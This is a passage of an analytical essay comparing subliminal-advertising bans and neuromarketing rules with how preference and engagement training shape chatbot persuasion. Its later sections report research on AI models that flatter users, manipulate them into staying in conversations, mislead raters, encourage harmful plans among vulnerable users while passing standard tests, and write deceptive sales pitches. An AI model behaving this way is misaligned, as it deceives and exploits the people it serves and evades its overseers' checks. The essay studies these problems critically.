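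Nobody seems to have looked for hidden messages systematically either. An FCC official said in 1981 that questions about subliminal advertising came up occasionally but that "no one has been caught doing it yet". That year, Charles Adams of the American Association of Advertising Agencies told a government hearing that, as far as he knew, nobody reviewed commercials for hidden messages. He thought such reviews unnecessary because a hidden message would require a conspiracy among the advertiser, the agency, the production house and the station. The Husker-Du commercial is a counterexample if the sponsor's explanation was true, because its hidden message involved only one young man at the production house.

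According to Time, the FCC also made an "emergency exception" to its policy for a Midwestern television station, reportedly KAKE-TV in Wichita, Kansas. This is probably the episode described in *First Amendment Dialogue and Subliminal Messages*, in which a Wichita station flashed a message urging a murderer to "contact the chief", and the murderer did not respond. The FCC had condemned subliminal messages whether or not they worked, but the exception made sense only if someone thought this message might work.

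The ban's most prominent test came in the 2000 presidential campaign. A Republican National Committee advertisement attacking Al Gore's plan to add prescription drugs to Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, showed the word "rats" for a split second. The advertisement ran for two weeks before the Gore campaign drew attention to it. Two Democratic senators, Ron Wyden and John Breaux, then asked the FCC to investigate. CBS News' *Dems Rat Out Bush To FCC* reported the reply of George W. Bush, the Republican candidate, that "one frame out of 900" was hardly a conspiracy. At the usual American rate of about 30 frames per second, 900 frames make a 30-second commercial, and one frame lasts about a thirtieth of a second.

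Both parties agreed that the word appeared in the advertisement but disagreed about why. Democrats suspected a hidden insult, while Republicans said the flash was meant to make the advertisement more visually interesting. The FCC regulates stations and could not discipline either campaign, so it wrote to 217 stations, according to CBS News' *FCC Launches 'Rats' Hunt*. It asked whether and how often they had shown the commercial, whether their executives had known about the word and, if so, why they had decided to broadcast it. The FCC quoted the 1974 notice in the letter but stressed that it had not reached a conclusion.

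On 9 March 2001, four months after the election, the FCC's Enforcement Bureau answered the senators. The FCC's *Daily Digest* (2001) lists a statement by Commissioner Gloria Tristani whose title describes the letter as dismissing their request for an investigation. The case was close to ideal for a bright-line ban, because anyone could play the recording frame by frame and nobody disputed the word itself. However, the FCC had asked the stations about their knowledge as well as the film, and the case ended without a finding that any of them had broken the policy.

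In August 2025 the FCC decided to delete the rulebook entry on subliminal perception, along with dozens of other broadcasting provisions that it considered obsolete or unnecessary. The FCC's *Delete, Delete, Delete* (2025) explains that entries of this type only listed documents for convenience and that repealing them "will not eliminate the policies at issue". The FCC's *Delete, Delete, Delete; Removal of Obsolete Regulations* (2025) set 20 October 2025 as the effective date unless the agency received significant objections first. The American ban on subliminal broadcasting thus consists of a policy announced in 1974, which the FCC kept during its deregulation campaign.

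### The Judas Priest case

The best-known lawsuit over a hidden message concerned a record rather than a broadcast. In December 1985 two young men in Nevada, Raymond Belknap and James Vance, shot themselves after spending hours drinking and listening to the British heavy metal band Judas Priest. Belknap died, and Vance was severely injured and died three years later. Their families sued the band and its record company, CBS, in *Vance v. CBS*, also known as *Vance v. Judas Priest*. They claimed that a song on the album *Stained Class* contained the hidden command "Do it".

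Before the trial, Judge Jerry Carr Whitehead ruled that the First Amendment does not protect subliminal messages, which allowed the families to try to prove their claim. He reasoned that such messages contribute nothing to the exchange of ideas and intrude on listeners who cannot refuse them. *First Amendment Dialogue and Subliminal Messages* makes a similar argument.

They failed in August 1990. The judge accepted that a sound resembling "do it" was on the record, but found that it arose by chance when the singer's breath coincided with a guitar sound on another track. He also found that the research presented in court did not establish that a subliminal message could lead people to do something so extreme. Other circumstances in the two men's lives could explain what they did.

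The decision came from a trial court, so other courts do not have to follow it, but it illustrates how much more has to be proved to win damages than to enforce a ban. The families had to prove both intention and cause, whereas the FCC's policy presumes intention and applies whatever the effect. The court's finding that the sound arose by chance is also relevant to trained persuasion. Nobody at the record company had selected the sound for its effect on listeners. A chatbot's first plaintive goodbyes also arise by chance, but training then favours the ones that work.

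### Why the bans lasted

One possible explanation is that the bans worked. Few cases have come to light in the United States, and the makers of the Husker-Du commercial withdrew it after people complained. But the low number of known cases is weak evidence if nobody is looking for them, and the broadcasters' code had not prevented that commercial. If the bans had kept companies from using a technique they wanted to use, they would be an encouraging precedent for restricting profitable techniques, since a short policy statement would have restrained an industry with almost no inspections or penalties. The enforcement record provides little support for that conclusion.

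Another explanation is that the technique was worthless. This fits most of the experiments, but it cannot explain why the bans began, since the broadcasters adopted theirs in 1958, when the evidence was still thin. It explains why nobody fought to repeal them only if companies knew the technique was useless, and some evidently did not. Around 1980 an engineer named Hal Becker was charging shops $4,800 a year for a device that mixed messages such as "I will not steal" into their background music. If worthlessness is the whole explanation, the bans offer no evidence about profitable techniques, because no company had to give up anything of value to obey them.

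The third explanation, that the industry lost nothing by giving up the technique, fits the record best. Unlike the second, it holds even if the technique works a little, because such a technique is easy to give up when ordinary, visible advertising does the same job. The clearest evidence is the response to the proposed alcohol rule. Thirteen brewers and advertising industry representatives submitted written comments, and eight industry speakers appeared at the 1981 hearing. According to *First Amendment Dialogue and Subliminal Messages*, none of them defended the use of subliminal messages. A minority, including the Wine Institute and the brewer Schlitz, supported the ban. Most of the others called it an unnecessary burden because the technique did not exist or other rules already prohibited it. Even Vicary, whose business depended on hidden messages, had told *Broadcasting Telecasting*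 that he did not fear regulation and only wanted to know "the rules of the road".

A ban can even save companies money. The same law review note mentions advertisers who favoured an effective ban before competition forced them into a subliminal arms race. If every cola brand pays for hidden messages that cancel each other out, a ban leaves all the brands better off. This would also be true of a technique that works, as long as it mainly moves customers from one company to another rather than making people buy or use more of everything in the category.

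Product placement shows what can happen when a banned practice is profitable. Britain long barred broadcasters from accepting payment for it but now permits it under the conditions in Schedule 11A. Ofcom's extracts list exclusions that include children's programmes, tobacco and prescription medicines. If the broadcaster made or commissioned the programme, it must also signal the placement at the start, at the end and after each advertising break. Parliament therefore replaced the ban on product placement with a disclosure rule and a set of exclusions, but kept the outright ban on subliminal advertising, which hardly anyone wanted to use.

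However, a ban can last even when it costs the industry a lot of money. American law has banned cigarette advertising on radio and television since the early 1970s, although broadcasters had earned a great deal from it. They challenged the ban in *Capital Broadcasting v. Mitchell* and lost, and the FCC manual still lists it among the rules that stations must follow. The cigarette ban had advantages that the rules on subliminal messages lacked. Congress had passed it as a law, anyone could recognise a cigarette commercial, and there was strong evidence that the product caused serious harm.

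If the bans on subliminal messages lasted mainly because they cost companies little, a regulator who tries to ban a profitable technique should expect companies to dispute the definition, ask for exemptions and offer notices instead. If a chatbot's reproachful goodbyes keep users talking, and the company earns more from longer conversations, giving them up would cost it money. In this respect, they are more like product placement or cigarette commercials than a flashed frame.

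## Neuromarketing and the rules on measuring brain responses

Viewers can see and hear everything in a commercial that a company has tested with brain scans, so a ban on subliminal messages does not normally apply. But they cannot tell that the company made several versions, measured a small group's brain responses to each, and broadcast the one that produced the strongest response. Nearly all the rules lawmakers have made for this kind of research protect the people tested rather than the audience.

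### From a brain response to a choice of commercial

Companies measure reactions because people are not always good at explaining what they want. *The Neuroscience of Marketing*, a review of the methods, notes that surveys and focus groups are weakened by people's faulty memories and limited insight into their own decisions. Surveys also miss implicit responses.

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) requires a participant to lie in a scanner, which detects changes in blood supply as parts of the brain become more active. Delpuech and Duée (2021), in *Neurosciences et loi de bioéthique*, describe the result as an indirect average that reveals little about the rapid exchanges that lead to a decision. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures the brain's electrical activity with sensors on the scalp. It is faster and can be done with a headband, but fMRI better detects activity deep in the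 brain. *The prediction of market-level food choices by the neural valuation signal* gives this advantage as the reason most studies that forecast sales from brain activity use fMRI.

Other methods do not record brain activity. Eye tracking records where people look and for how long. Skin conductance rises when people sweat slightly, which indicates excitement but not whether they are enjoying themselves. Measuring reaction times requires only a keyboard. A company can use tests like Muscarella and colleagues' experiment with hidden logos to find out what people associate with its brand.

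Suppose a cola company has filmed two endings for a commercial, one on a beach and one at a birthday party. A research firm recruits 30 people who resemble the company's customers and shows them both endings in random order. Analysts average the group's signals from a brain region that responds to rewards. If the beach ending produces a stronger average signal, the company broadcasts that ending. The firm might also use EEG or eye tracking to find the second at which attention drops, so that the company can cut that shot. The company can use these results without knowing why the beach ending works, and the participants may not know either.

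### Whether brain responses predict sales

This procedure is worth paying for only if brain scans of 30 people can be used to predict what millions of others will buy. Berns and Moore (2011), in *A neural predictor of cultural popularity*, tested this with music. In 2006 they downloaded 120 songs by unsigned or little-known artists. They scanned 32 adolescents while each listened to 15-second clips of 60 songs and rated them from one to five stars. Usable images came from 27 of the participants. In 2010 the researchers found sales figures for 87 of the songs.

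Activity in the nucleus accumbens, a brain region that responds to rewards, had a correlation of 0.32 with the logarithm of sales, so it accounted for about 10% of the variation on that scale. The researchers used a logarithmic scale because a few songs sold far more than the rest. The star ratings had a correlation of only 0.11, which could easily be due to chance.

This comparison favours brain scans less than it seems to. With only 87 songs, part of the gap between the two correlations could be due to chance, and Berns and Moore acknowledge that better questions might have produced better forecasts than a star rating. The scans were also poor at identifying hits, defined as songs that sold at least 15,000 copies. The model correctly identified 80% of the other songs but only 30% of the hits. Discover notes that the sales figures included albums and compilations, which people may have bought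 for a different song. It also quotes the neuroeconomist Antonio Rangel, who thought that scans might supplement surveys but added, "I would not invest in a company based on this".

*When Brain Beats Behavior* (Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson, 2017) made a more demanding comparison, because its participants made choices as well as giving ratings. Thirty people in a scanner read appeals for 36 documentary films on the crowdfunding website Kickstarter and decided whether to contribute money that the researchers had given them. The researchers carried out one decision, drawn at random. Half of the films later reached their funding targets. A model based on the participants' choices and ratings sorted successes from failures with 52.9% accuracy, not significantly better than guessing, while a model based on brain activity reached 59.1%. In a second experiment with 32 people, the figures were 55.8%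 and 61.1%.

The participants' ratings, however, matched their own decisions more often than their brain activity did (86.4% versus 57.8%). The researchers' explanation is that people have similar first emotional reactions but then weigh considerations in a more personal way. *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice* (Genevsky, Tong and Knutson, 2025) supports this. It found that the accuracy of forecasts from behaviour depended on how closely the participants resembled the people in the market, while forecasts from brain activity worked regardless of the resemblance.

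However, much simpler methods might have predicted the results as well as the brain scans did. In the second crowdfunding experiment, 22 of the 36 films failed, so somebody who predicted failure every time would also have been right 61.1% of the time. That comparison is unfair if the researchers balanced the numbers of successes and failures before testing the model, but the paper describes this step only for the participants' own choices. In the first experiment, 83% of the films whose appeal showed a face reached their target, compared with 17% of those that showed a place. Anyone who had known this in advance could have made better predictions than the scans did by looking at the pictures, although brain activity still improved the predictions after the researchers accounted for the type of picture.

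Venkatraman and colleagues compared questionnaires with several physiological methods on television commercials and found that fMRI added the most to forecasts of how sales would respond. Other researchers have used EEG to forecast the success of film trailers and the popularity of YouTube videos, according to *The prediction of market-level food choices by the neural valuation signal*.

The evidence supports a small advantage for brain scans over asking the same few people simple questions, but it doesn't establish an advantage over surveying many more people. A company can survey thousands of customers far more easily than it can scan them, and neither the song study nor the crowdfunding study compared its scans with a survey of that size.

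### Measuring a response and controlling it

In an early paper on the ethics of neuromarketing, Murphy, Illes and Reiner separated the risks to research participants from the risks to the public. A participant might learn from a scan that they have a tumour, or find that a company has kept their data. The public would be at risk if the method became effective enough to influence people in ways they could not detect.

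The usual reply to this second worry is that measuring a response does not control it. *Consumer Behaviour through the Eyes of Neurophysiological Measures* calls neuromarketing a form of market research and denies that it can find a "buy button" in the brain. The forecasts described above support that denial, because a method that tells successful appeals from failures about 60% of the time does not give anyone control over what customers buy.

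But companies measure responses in order to choose between commercials, and that choice changes what the audience sees. Suppose that brain responses predicted the sales of commercials as well as they predicted the sales of songs, and that responses and sales both followed a bell curve. A company with two versions would then pick the better seller about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. If it made ten versions and broadcast the one with the strongest response, that version would on average sell better than about two thirds of such commercials. This gain is modest, and a good survey could produce a similar one. But it comes from influencing people who were never scanned, and repeated rounds of selection could increase it, much as training on ratings or clicks does without any brain measurement.

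Whether this is wrong depends partly on what produces the response. A commercial may score well because it explains the product clearly or because it exploits loneliness, and activity in the nucleus accumbens does not distinguish between the two. *Neuromarketing and consumer neuroscience* lists as separate questions whether companies should use brain imaging to maximise profit at all and whether it violates consumers' privacy. Consent from the 30 participants can address only their own privacy, so it does not resolve whether the practice is wrong.

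Early campaigners against neuromarketing were worried about the public. They objected to research at Emory University in Atlanta, partly because they thought a university should not use medical technology to help companies sell. The song study later came from Emory, whose review board approved the procedures. Such boards, by contrast, examine how a study treats its participants. That focus goes back to documents such as the Belmont report of 1979. Delpuech and Duée recount that the report set out principles for American research on human subjects, including respect for their autonomy and a duty not to harm them.

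The neuromarketing industry has also written its own code of ethics. The code mainly covers participants' consent, their privacy and the honesty of researchers' claims, so a firm can comply with these parts whatever its client does with the results.

Consumer groups complained to the FTC about Frito-Lay, the maker of Doritos, over its marketing to teenagers, including its use of neuromarketing. The FTC had no specific rule on neuromarketing, although Antonopoulos notes in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* that its general powers can cover the collection, use and sharing of neural data. To act on behalf of the teenagers who saw the advertisements, however, the FTC would have to show that the marketing itself was unfair or deceptive, not just that the company had brain scans on file.

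### France's closed list of uses

France restricts brain imaging itself. Since July 2011, Article 16-14 of its Civil Code has allowed it only for medicine, scientific research and expert evidence in court. People must consent in writing to a stated purpose and can withdraw their consent at any time. The article does not mention marketing, but Desmoulin-Canselier (2020), in *La loi de bioéthique protège-t-elle contre le neurodéterminisme ?*, explains that the list of permitted uses is closed, so it excludes marketing, insurance and hiring. The list made some practices illegal before they could develop, but the article sets no specific penalty for breaking it.

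This is a bright-line ban, but it is unclear where the permitted uses end. If a university studies how commercials affect the brain and a company later uses the findings, the scans may still count as scientific research.

French politicians also disagreed about which techniques to cover. During the revision of the law, the government wanted to replace "imaging" with "recording of brain activity", which would have included more methods. In June 2020 deputies adopted an amendment by Eliaou, Mbaye and colleagues that added the "exploration" of brain activity. In May 2021 they adopted another, by Berta, that returned to imaging alone, and the current text in French Business Law's *Article 16-14 of the French Civil Code* keeps that wording. Desmoulin-Canselier counts EEG as a type of imaging, but the government's proposal suggests that this was not obvious. Eye tracking and skin conductance are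 not brain imaging on any ordinary reading, so a firm could use them instead.

France's national ethics committee opposed using fMRI in court and for neuromarketing. The scientific objection to its use in court, as Delpuech and Duée explain, is that researchers draw their conclusions from groups, so a scan cannot establish a fact about one person. The revised law accordingly excludes functional imaging from expert evidence. This objection is weaker against neuromarketing, because a company choosing a commercial needs only the group average.

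The article also restricts who may scan people and for what purposes, but not which commercials may appear. Its text does not stop a French channel from showing a commercial that a company tested in a scanner abroad.

### Brain data in Chile and the American states

Chile and several American states focus on the data. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to require special protection for brain activity and information derived from it. The first major case concerned Guido Girardi, who had used the Insight, an EEG headset from the American company Emotiv. Chile's Supreme Court ruled on his complaint on 9 August 2023 (Cornejo-Plaza et al., 2024). According to Stanford Law School's *Even Chile’s Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone*, the court found that Emotiv had violated his rights to mental integrity and privacy by storing his data, and ordered the company to delete them.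 Emotiv told Context that it would promptly do so.

The case was not about advertising, but it shows what a right over one's own data can achieve. If a company had used Girardi's data and that of 29 other people to choose the beach ending, deleting his record would not have changed the commercial. Viewers who had never worn a headset would have had no data to delete.

In the United States, Colorado and California passed laws on neural data in 2024, followed by Montana and Connecticut in 2025 and Vermont in 2026. Pluribus News reported that Delaware's legislature had passed a sixth bill, which was then awaiting the governor's signature. These laws have attracted little opposition. California's passed 38 to 0 in the Senate and 76 to 0 in the Assembly (Collins, 2026, *US State Legislation to Protect Neural Data*).

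Colorado's law may not apply to neuromarketing. Fortune (2024) reports that it protects brain data only if a company collects them to identify someone, as it might with a fingerprint, and not to see how the brain reacts to a stimulus. A company that tests two commercials collects brain data to see how people react to each one.

Connecticut's definition covers information from measuring the central nervous system (the brain and spinal cord). Risk Management Magazine's *State of Mind* (2026) explains that companies generally need consent to process such data unless the processing is reasonably necessary, and that they also need consent to use it for targeted advertising. A headset company, for example, would need a customer's permission to use their brain activity to choose which advertisements to show them. But the rule protects the customer only because the customer is also the person measured.

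Montana goes further by requiring express consent to collect neural data and to use it in marketing and research. Its law also covers the nerves outside the brain and spinal cord, but excludes non-neural information that companies derive from the physical effects of neural activity. This exclusion would probably cover eye movements and might cover skin conductance. Future of Privacy Forum's *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem* adds that California exempts inferred data, while Connecticut has neither exemption explicitly. A firm could therefore face different rules for the same experiment in different states. In each of these states, it could satisfy the consent requirements by asking the 30 people in the laboratory.

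### UNESCO's attempt to reach the audience

In November 2025 the member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology. It is broader than the national rules in two ways. According to UNESCO, it covers eye tracking, heart rate and skin conductance when someone can use them to infer a person's mental state. In paragraph 140, UNESCO also asks governments to address neuromarketing together with nudging, advertising during sleep and recommender systems, the programs that select what people see next on a website.

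The Sociable's *UN finalizes neurotech ethics draft, to be adopted at General Conference* (2025) quotes the draft that negotiators agreed in May 2025. The draft's neuromarketing clause, which resembles the national rules, calls for disclosure and informed consent so that "participants in neuromarketing research or campaigns" know about the methods, risks and intentions. By contrast, the clause on nudging, which it describes as influencing people's decisions "often without their explicit awareness", rejects the use of neural and similar data for this purpose in political messages and commercial advertising.

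Read broadly, the nudging clause would prohibit the cola company from using its participants' brain data to choose the beach ending, because the choice influences viewers who do not know about the test. But the neuromarketing clause would then have little left to regulate, since the main purpose of neuromarketing is to choose more effective advertisements. The two clauses fit together better if the nudging clause concerns a company that reads a person's own signals and adjusts its messages to that person. This narrower reading again leaves viewers of an ordinary commercial unprotected.

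The final text appears to have kept this structure. The law firm blog Inside Privacy summarises it as a call to prohibit manipulative uses of neural data in recommender systems, restrict nudging with such data, ban marketing during sleep and set specific rules for neuromarketing. The text is not binding, so these measures depend on governments writing them into law.

| Rule | What it covers | Protection for the people measured | Protection for viewers nobody measured |
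|---|---|---|---|
| France, Article 16-14 | Brain imaging | Written consent, and no use for marketing | None directly |
| Chile, 2021 amendment and 2023 ruling | Brain activity and information derived from it | Deletion of stored data | None in the ruling |
| Colorado | Brain data that identify a person | Consent in certain circumstances | None |
| Connecticut | Data from the brain and spinal cord | Consent, including for targeted advertising | None |
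| Montana | Data from the whole nervous system, with exclusions | Express consent, including for marketing use | None |
| UNESCO, 2025 | Neural data and other signs of mental states | Informed consent | Possibly, through the advice on nudging |

### Why the rules stop at the people measured

The gap exists because lawmakers borrowed from medicine and data protection, where the person at risk is the patient or the person whose record a company holds. France placed its rule in a bioethics law, and Desmoulin-Canselier reports that the rules on genetic tests served as a model in the parliamentary debates of 2011. Montana added neural data to its Genetic Information Privacy Act. A genetic test can reveal intimate facts about the person who takes it, but it does not usually help a company influence other people.

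Regulators also have a practical reason to protect study participants rather than viewers. A regulator can identify 30 participants, read their consent forms and ask where their data went. The commercial may reach millions of viewers, and the harm to each, if any, may be a slightly greater chance of buying a drink. To protect them, the regulator would have to judge the commercial or its effects, which is expensive work that a consent rule avoids.

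Advertising law already forbids false claims, however a company discovered that they work, so one could argue that the audience needs no special protection. That argument is reasonable while brain measurement adds only a little to what surveys can do. It becomes less convincing as companies get better at selecting effective commercials, since a commercial can exploit a weakness without making a false claim.

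A company can use ratings and time spent to train a chatbot to produce certain human reactions without recording anyone's brain activity, so a consent rule for neural data would not limit what the company trains the chatbot to maximise. If a legislature extended the rule to ratings, the company would need consent from the users who gave them, but the chatbot could still apply what it learned to everyone else.

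## How training on human reactions produces persuasion

Ratings and clicks are much cruder measurements than brain scans, but a company can collect millions of them and adjust its model after every batch. Training can therefore turn a slight preference among raters into a strong tendency in the model, and the mathematics of preference training can be used to estimate how strong.

### From comparisons to scores

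In preference training, developers usually use raters' choices between pairs of answers to train a **reward model**, a second model that gives every answer a score, written r. The most common link between scores and choices, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) set out in *Direct Preference Optimization*, is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives the chance that answer A beats answer B as

σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

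The function σ converts a gap between two scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Developers adjust the reward model until these probabilities fit the raters' choices as closely as possible.

Suppose two answers are equally accurate, but one opens by praising the user's question. If raters choose the flattering answer 55% of the time, the gap in scores is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. Raters would probably not notice this preference in themselves, because someone who judged 100 such pairs would pick the flattering answer about 55 times, which could easily happen by chance.

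### From scores to habits

The developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The number β sets the size of this penalty, so a larger β keeps the model closer to the original. In theory, the best balance between score and penalty multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's score, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 100%.

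With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a flattering answer over an equivalent plain one by exp(0.20/0.1), or about 7.4. If the original model flattered in 10% of its answers, the trained model flatters in (0.10 × 7.4)/(0.10 × 7.4 + 0.90), or about 45%. With β = 0.05, the factor is about 55 and the share is about 86%, even though raters still prefer flattery only 55% of the time.

| How often raters prefer the flattering answer | Share of flattering answers after training, β = 0.1 | Share after training, β = 0.05 |
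|---|---|---|
| 52% | 20% | 36% |
| 55% | 45% | 86% |
| 60% | 86% | Over 99% |

These figures assume that every flattering answer has the same advantage and that nothing else about the answers affects their scores. They also assume that the reward model has learned the raters' preferences perfectly, that training reaches the theoretical best compromise, and that no other score discourages flattery. Real training meets none of these conditions exactly, so the table illustrates how a small bias can grow and does not forecast any product's behaviour.

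The same arithmetic explains why flattery can increase while a model improves in other ways. If raters prefer an accurate answer to an inaccurate one 60% of the time, accuracy adds about 0.41 to an answer's score, twice as much as flattery. A correct answer without flattery then scores higher than a flattering wrong one, but a flattering correct answer scores highest. Training therefore makes the model both more accurate and more flattering, and a test of accuracy alone would miss the increase in flattery.

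Some developers don't use a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues' method trains the language model directly on the raters' choices and aims at the same theoretical result. An investigator would then have no reward model to examine, but could infer gaps in scores by comparing the language model before and after training. In the example, a factor of 7.4 with β = 0.1 implies a gap of 0.1 × ln 7.4, which is again 0.20.

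### What raters reward

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, tested whether publicly available reward models favour answers that agree with users' mistakes. They took factual questions and added a wrong suggestion from the user, or had the user challenge the model's first answer. For each question, a model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions.

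The researchers next generated several ordinary answers to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Choosing from more candidates produced more agreement with the user's mistake on questions where the reward model gave agreement a higher score than correction, and more corrections on the rest. Preference training can therefore make a model more truthful on most questions and less truthful on a large minority. Overall, however, a model that had gone through full reinforcement learning agreed with users' mistakes more often than it had before that training.

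Raters may reward agreement because it feels supportive, or because they share the user's mistaken belief. Shapira and colleagues suspect that this bias toward agreement is stronger when the person who asked the question also rates the answer. They did not test this, but it would apply to a chatbot's thumbs-up button.

Other biases have nothing to do with agreement. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), 94 people rated pairs of answers in text or audio. They gave higher ratings to longer answers, especially in text, and to whichever answer came second. A model can learn to write longer answers, but it has no control over which answer comes second, so developers can cancel out the order effect by showing pairs in random order. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's site for comparing chatbots, warns that an answer's opening words can sway votes disproportionately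 and that people may mistake a fast response for a reliable one.

A bias of this type may also have entered the reward models. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) found that common words tended to score higher than rare ones in all ten reward models for one prompt, and in at least seven of the ten for two other prompts. The paper compares this to the mere exposure effect in people. However, reward models are usually built from language models, whose training text contains common words far more often than rare ones, so the bias need not come from the raters.

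### Training on engagement

Training on engagement replaces the rater's choice with a measurement of the user's behaviour. The score might be how many messages a user sends after a reply, how many minutes they stay or whether they return the next day. The weighting by exp(r/β) can stay the same. But nobody asks users for their opinion, so a reply can score well even if they dislike it.

The score also comes from the person in the conversation. As Williams and colleagues point out, a model normally knows nothing about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that are common among raters. When a user gives the score instead, the model can learn much more about that person from their messages.

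As with the reproachful goodbyes, neither method requires anyone to know which reaction the model is triggering, because the training data record the result but not the reason. If one rater prefers answer A for its clear explanation and another prefers it for its compliment, both choices are recorded as "A beat B". A user who stays out of interest and one who stays to complain may both add three messages to the count.

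An experiment by De Freitas and colleagues suggests what an engagement score might favour at the end of a conversation. They had GPT-4o play the user in short chats with six companion apps and collected 200 replies to goodbyes from each app. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies were manipulative, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, gave no manipulative replies.

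They then tested some of these replies on 1,161 people who had chatted with an experimental companion for 15 minutes. Participants sent an average of 0.23 further messages after a neutral goodbye, 0.93 after a plea that began "I exist solely for you, remember?", and 3.60 after the chatbot said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they went. Curiosity helped explain the effect of the last reply, and anger helped explain the increases after all the manipulative replies. Enjoyment and guilt explained none of the increases.

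Suppose a company set β = 1 and scored each reply by the number of further messages it drew. If the plea and the "one more thing" hook each began as 1% of the chatbot's goodbyes, the formula would raise the hook to about 23% and the plea to only about 1.6%. A chatbot that keeps users talking by making them feel guilty might therefore shift to making them curious if training continued.

Training on a longer-term score, such as return visits, would not necessarily prevent this. In another experiment with 1,137 people, the plea raised participants' stated intention to abandon the app from about 46 to 70 on a 100-point scale. The hook did not raise it, although participants rated the hook as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. A company that trained on return visits would therefore have a reason to remove the plea but not the hook.

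### A training run and a neuromarketing laboratory

The cola company that tested a beach ending and a party ending also chose a message by people's reactions, without needing to know why one worked better. Its laboratory used a scanner, which can detect reactions that people cannot report. A chatbot company has only what its users do and say, but it has far more data. The laboratory scanned 30 people, whereas OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week in April 2025.

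People wrote and filmed both cola endings, so somebody had considered each one before the test. But a language model writes its own variations, so a tactic can develop over several rounds without anyone having read an example of it.

A neuromarketing laboratory's work results in a commercial that an executive has to approve and anyone can watch. Training on human reactions instead gives a model a tendency to persuade, and the words it produces differ for each user and can depend on what that user has revealed. An executive who approves the model may never see its reply to a particular lonely user.

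A company can also generate several replies and send the one that scores best, without retraining the chatbot. If 10% of replies are flattering and the flattering ones always score higher, choosing the best of 12 produces flattery 72% of the time, which is the chance that at least one of the 12 is flattering.

### Experiments with simulated audiences

Williams and colleagues tested what happens when only a few users reward bad behaviour. They trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 on conversations in which simulated users asked a therapy chatbot about problems such as drug use and violence. Most users rewarded sound advice. A small group, whose descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement of their harmful plans. Even when this group made up only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage its members while still giving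 the others appropriate advice. The model could also use other differences in the users' backgrounds to tell the two groups apart.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language did not detect the problem. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no differently from the original. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the test scores but did little to prevent the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up 75% of the data.

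The researchers also used another AI model to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking experiment it led the model to steer users away from booking instead of lying that bookings had succeeded. The filter was less likely to catch this new behavior.

Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues that used real people instead of simulated ones. In it, preference training led models to mislead human raters about whether answers to factual and programming questions were correct.

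El and Zou simulated markets instead of individual users. Two small models wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts, and 20 simulated people with different personalities chose between two versions of each. El and Zou then trained the models on the versions the majority preferred. One resulting pitch described a watch case as soft silicone, although silicone was not in the product description.

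In its best-known figures, the paper reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two numbers come from different training methods. The 14% is a relative increase, from 2.28% of pitches to 2.60%. The largest rise was in social media posts, where one model's rate of disinformation went from 1.66% to 4.79%, while the other model's rate fell from 7.78% to 5.53%.

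El and Zou also asked people to compare sales pitches that one of the models wrote before and after training. Participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), so its persuasiveness carried over from simulated customers to real ones. Falsehoods can explain hardly any of this gain, because training added them to only about 0.3% of the pitches. Most of the gain must have come from changes that the misrepresentation check did not detect, which may have been harmless, such as clearer writing.

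### The GPT-4o update

The April 2025 update to GPT-4o is the best-documented case in which training on user ratings seems to have contributed to a problem in a widely used product. OpenAI first tried to limit the damage by changing the model's standing instructions, then withdrew the update.

Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to positive user tests. Those tests could not easily have caught the model's flattery, because they relied on the same sort of reaction as the training. If users give flattery a thumbs-up in training, they will probably do so in a trial as well.

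The case has two weaknesses as evidence about trained persuasion. It is unclear how much the user ratings contributed to the model's behavior, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI's account does not compare versions with and without the ratings. The account also describes how the model behaved but does not measure its effect on users' beliefs or decisions.

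Experiments on flattering chatbots help to fill this second gap. According to *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026), Cheng and colleagues found that chatbots that fully affirmed users' opinions made users less willing to repair their relationships with other people and more trusting of the chatbot. A company that trained its chatbot on users' trust or satisfaction would reward the answers that did this harm.

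*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) followed some of its 3,075 participants for three weeks. Flattering chatbots consistently made people feel good in the moment but did not increase their intellectual humility or their sense of connection to others. The paper suggests that effortless understanding from a chatbot leads people to expect more from their friends.

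People in distress may receive more flattery from AI models. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) found that models agreed with users more when the users' messages included emotional context. The paper's ethical discussion treats this as a strategy for sustaining engagement, but models could also have learned the pattern from ordinary text, in which people tend to comfort somebody who is upset.

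Other evidence is less alarming. The classroom paper also describes a four-week randomised trial by Fang and colleagues, in which the type of chatbot assigned to participants had no significant effect. Participants who chose to use their chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it, but lonely people may use chatbots more. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analysed online discussions of ChatGPT's flattery and found that about 10% expressed positive feelings, for example because the chatbot had supported someone through a difficult time.

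### Political persuasion and plain information

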